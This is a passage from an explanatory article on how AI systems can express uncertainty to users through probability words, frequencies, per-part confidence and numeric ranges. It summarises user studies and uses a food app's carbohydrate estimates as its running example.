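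Newer models seem closer to people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability expressed by 11 words and phrases, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models, a difference of about 5 points per word. That is enough to matter in a sentence such as "side effects are unlikely", because the reader would infer a lower risk than the model assigns to the word.

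The models and people differed most on "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. But few people read the word as 37%. Some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so no single number from a model could match both groups.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, was off by 26.8 points, more than the 25 it would average by always answering "50". An app that turns a calibrated 80% into a word could therefore lose much of the information, depending on the model. Showing the number beside the word avoids this, and Kejriwal suggests that systems give numerical ranges alongside such words.

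### Frequencies and the question "out of what?"

A frequency shows which cases a percentage is based on. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared the two formats in a study of 86 people, who imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted their risk of heart disease. One display said that the AI was 90% confident. The other added that the AI had been right for 180 (90%) of 200 residents with the same age, blood pressure and triglycerides (a type of blood fat).

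The longer version rules out several misreadings. It gives a number of people, so readers shouldn't take 90% as the share of the explanation that is accurate, and it makes clear that the AI was wrong about 20 similar residents. It also lets readers question the comparison. One of the imaginary residents smoked ten cigarettes a day, but smoking wasn't among the features that made the 200 residents "like you", so she could reasonably doubt that the 90% applied to her.

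People rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction, before and after seeing the confidence. Two groups saw one format each, and a third saw the plain percentage first and then the frequency. The table gives the average change from the rating before any confidence appeared.

| Participants | Display | Change at 90% | Change at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw one format | Percentage | +0.43 | −0.14 |
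| Saw one format | With frequency | +0.57 | −0.38 |
| Saw both | Percentage | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Saw both | With frequency | +0.64 | −0.33 |

The level of confidence clearly affected acceptance, but the format made no significant difference. The frequency format also didn't consistently make people respond more to the level. With frequencies, the gap in acceptance between 90% and 65% confidence was wider among people who saw only one format (0.95 points, compared with 0.57) but slightly narrower among those who saw both (0.97, compared with 1.10). Self-rated numeracy made no significant difference either.

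People who had seen both formats chose the frequency as better support for a decision 90 times out of 116, and the plain percentage 10 times. The frequency display also included the percentage, so it gave them more information. The experiment measured whether people accepted predictions, and its confidence figures were invented, so it can't show whether either format helps people accept the right ones.

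Some displays gave a smaller group, such as 18 of 20 residents instead of 180 of 200. A plain "90%" doesn't show this difference, which matters because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97% for 18 of 20, and from 85% to 93% for 180 of 200. People who saw only the frequency format became more willing to accept predictions backed by 200 cases and less willing to accept those backed by 20. But the design used only four combinations of risk, confidence and group size, so this result could also arise if confidence mattered more for predictions of high risk.

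#### Did a frequency help people judge skin photos?

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports stronger evidence for frequencies. Fifty people judged whether 15 skin photos showed cancer, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The verdict appeared either alone or with the AI's confidence shown as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a frequency based on the calibrated percentage.

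When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if its confidence was high, but only when that confidence was shown as a frequency. With either kind of percentage, switching was unrelated to confidence. Higher percentages did lead people to switch more in the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, so people don't generally ignore percentages.

The frequency display may also have worked for an unintended reason. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, users read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The 51 is roughly 72% of 72, so the display in effect squares the confidence. The same method gives about 90 at 95% confidence and 36 at 60%. Someone who read the last number as a score out of 100 would see a drop of 54 points between 95% and 60% confidence, instead of 35, and might react more strongly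 to low confidence. A simpler sentence would be "Of 100 photos like this that the AI calls benign, 72 are benign", but Cao and colleagues didn't test one like it.

The frequency format didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people switched to the wrong answer in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence display, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These differences could easily be due to chance. With only about a dozen people per format, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The link between the frequency format and switching also needs a larger test.

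### Confidence for each part of an answer

A food app could show separate percentages, such as 95% for the dish name and 60% for the carbohydrate estimate being within 10 g, so users would know which to check. But more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful, as Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found with medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

Their 192 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, and could open links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty. The others saw it in one of three forms:

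- a bar with one figure for the whole answer
- a diagram with a figure for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
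| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, by about 6 points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Perhaps a few red words in an answer made the unshaded words look verified. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but others found it distracting.

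People who saw the diagram were less sure of their own answers, yet they opened links about 40% less often and searched the web about 30% less often than people who saw no uncertainty. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, as some interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* did with a high percentage.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the source of their numbers. The bar and the diagram used figures the model wrote, while the shading used token probabilities. Token probabilities depend on the wording, so a dark red word doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose not to check whether the figures matched accuracy. Better-calibrated figures for each part might have helped more.

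### Ranges for quantities

Restaurant menus show calories as a range for dishes that customers can vary. In *‘How many calories are in my burrito?’*, Liu, Bettman and colleagues (2014) tested whether these ranges help. They asked customers leaving a Chipotle in North Carolina to estimate the calories in their order. Some first saw the range for their menu item, which for a burrito was 410 to 1,185 kcal.

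*A simple tweak makes calorie labeling more effective*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, reports that customers who saw no range guessed 630 kcal for burritos that had about 900. Those who saw the range also guessed too low, but by less. For burrito bowls, customers who saw no range guessed about right on average, and seeing one made no significant difference.

Part of the remaining error came from people misunderstanding the range. The 410 kcal burrito contains only beans in a tortilla, but people tended to imagine a "healthy" burrito with several fillings, so they placed their own order too close to the bottom of the range. In two further online experiments with 1,164 people in total, estimates improved again when the menu explained what the smallest and largest versions contained.

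These results suggest that an app should explain the ends of its ranges, but they don't show that a range works better than a percentage, because the comparison was with menus that gave no calorie information. A menu range also means something different from an AI's 80% range. It covers every burrito a customer could order, whereas the AI's range is expected to miss the true value for one meal in five.

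#### One estimate shown in two ways

An app could describe the same plate of noodles as "45 g carbohydrate, 80% confident" or as "30 to 60 g, right for 8 meals in 10", though none of these experiments tested this example.

The first version gives no tolerance. Suppose the app's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and 80% of its estimates are within 15 g. The app could then truthfully attach any of these percentages to its 45 g:

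| Counts as right if the true figure is | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 to 50 g | 33% |
| 35 to 55 g | 61% |
| 30 to 60 g | 80% |
| 22 to 68 g | 95% |

The range makes clear which of these meanings applies and how the uncertainty could affect treatment. Someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate would take 4.5 units for an estimated 45 g, but would need 3 units if the meal had 30 g and 6 units if it had 60 g.

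A user could still misread "30 to 60 g" as a firm limit, especially if they are used to menu ranges, although the true value would be outside it for 2 meals in 10. They might also think 31 g is as likely as 45 g, when 45 g is more likely with a bell curve. The wording "right for 8 meals in 10" helps with the first problem, and keeping 45 g on the display as the best estimate helps with the second.

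### Every format needs a tested number

Changing the format doesn't correct a wrong number. If an app shows 80% on dishes it names correctly only 60% of the time, rewording that as "right on 160 of 200 photos like this" leaves the same 20-point error. The new wording may be more misleading, because it sounds like the result of a real test. A developer shouldn't get the 160 by multiplying an unchecked 80% by 200. Ranges can also be wrong, as Lian's were on photos from outside the cafeteria.

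Each display also needs a defined event and its own test:

| Display | What the developer must define | What to test on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably pad thai" | Which dishes count as pad thai | Whether "probably" answers are right as often as users take the word to mean |
| "Right on 160 of 200 photos like this" | Which photos are "like this" | Whether the hit rate is still about 80% |
| "Name 95%, carbohydrate 60%" | How close the carbohydrate figure must be | The hit rate for each part separately |
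| "30 to 60 g, right for 8 meals in 10" | Which meals the 8 in 10 covers | How often the range contains the weighed value, and how wide it is |
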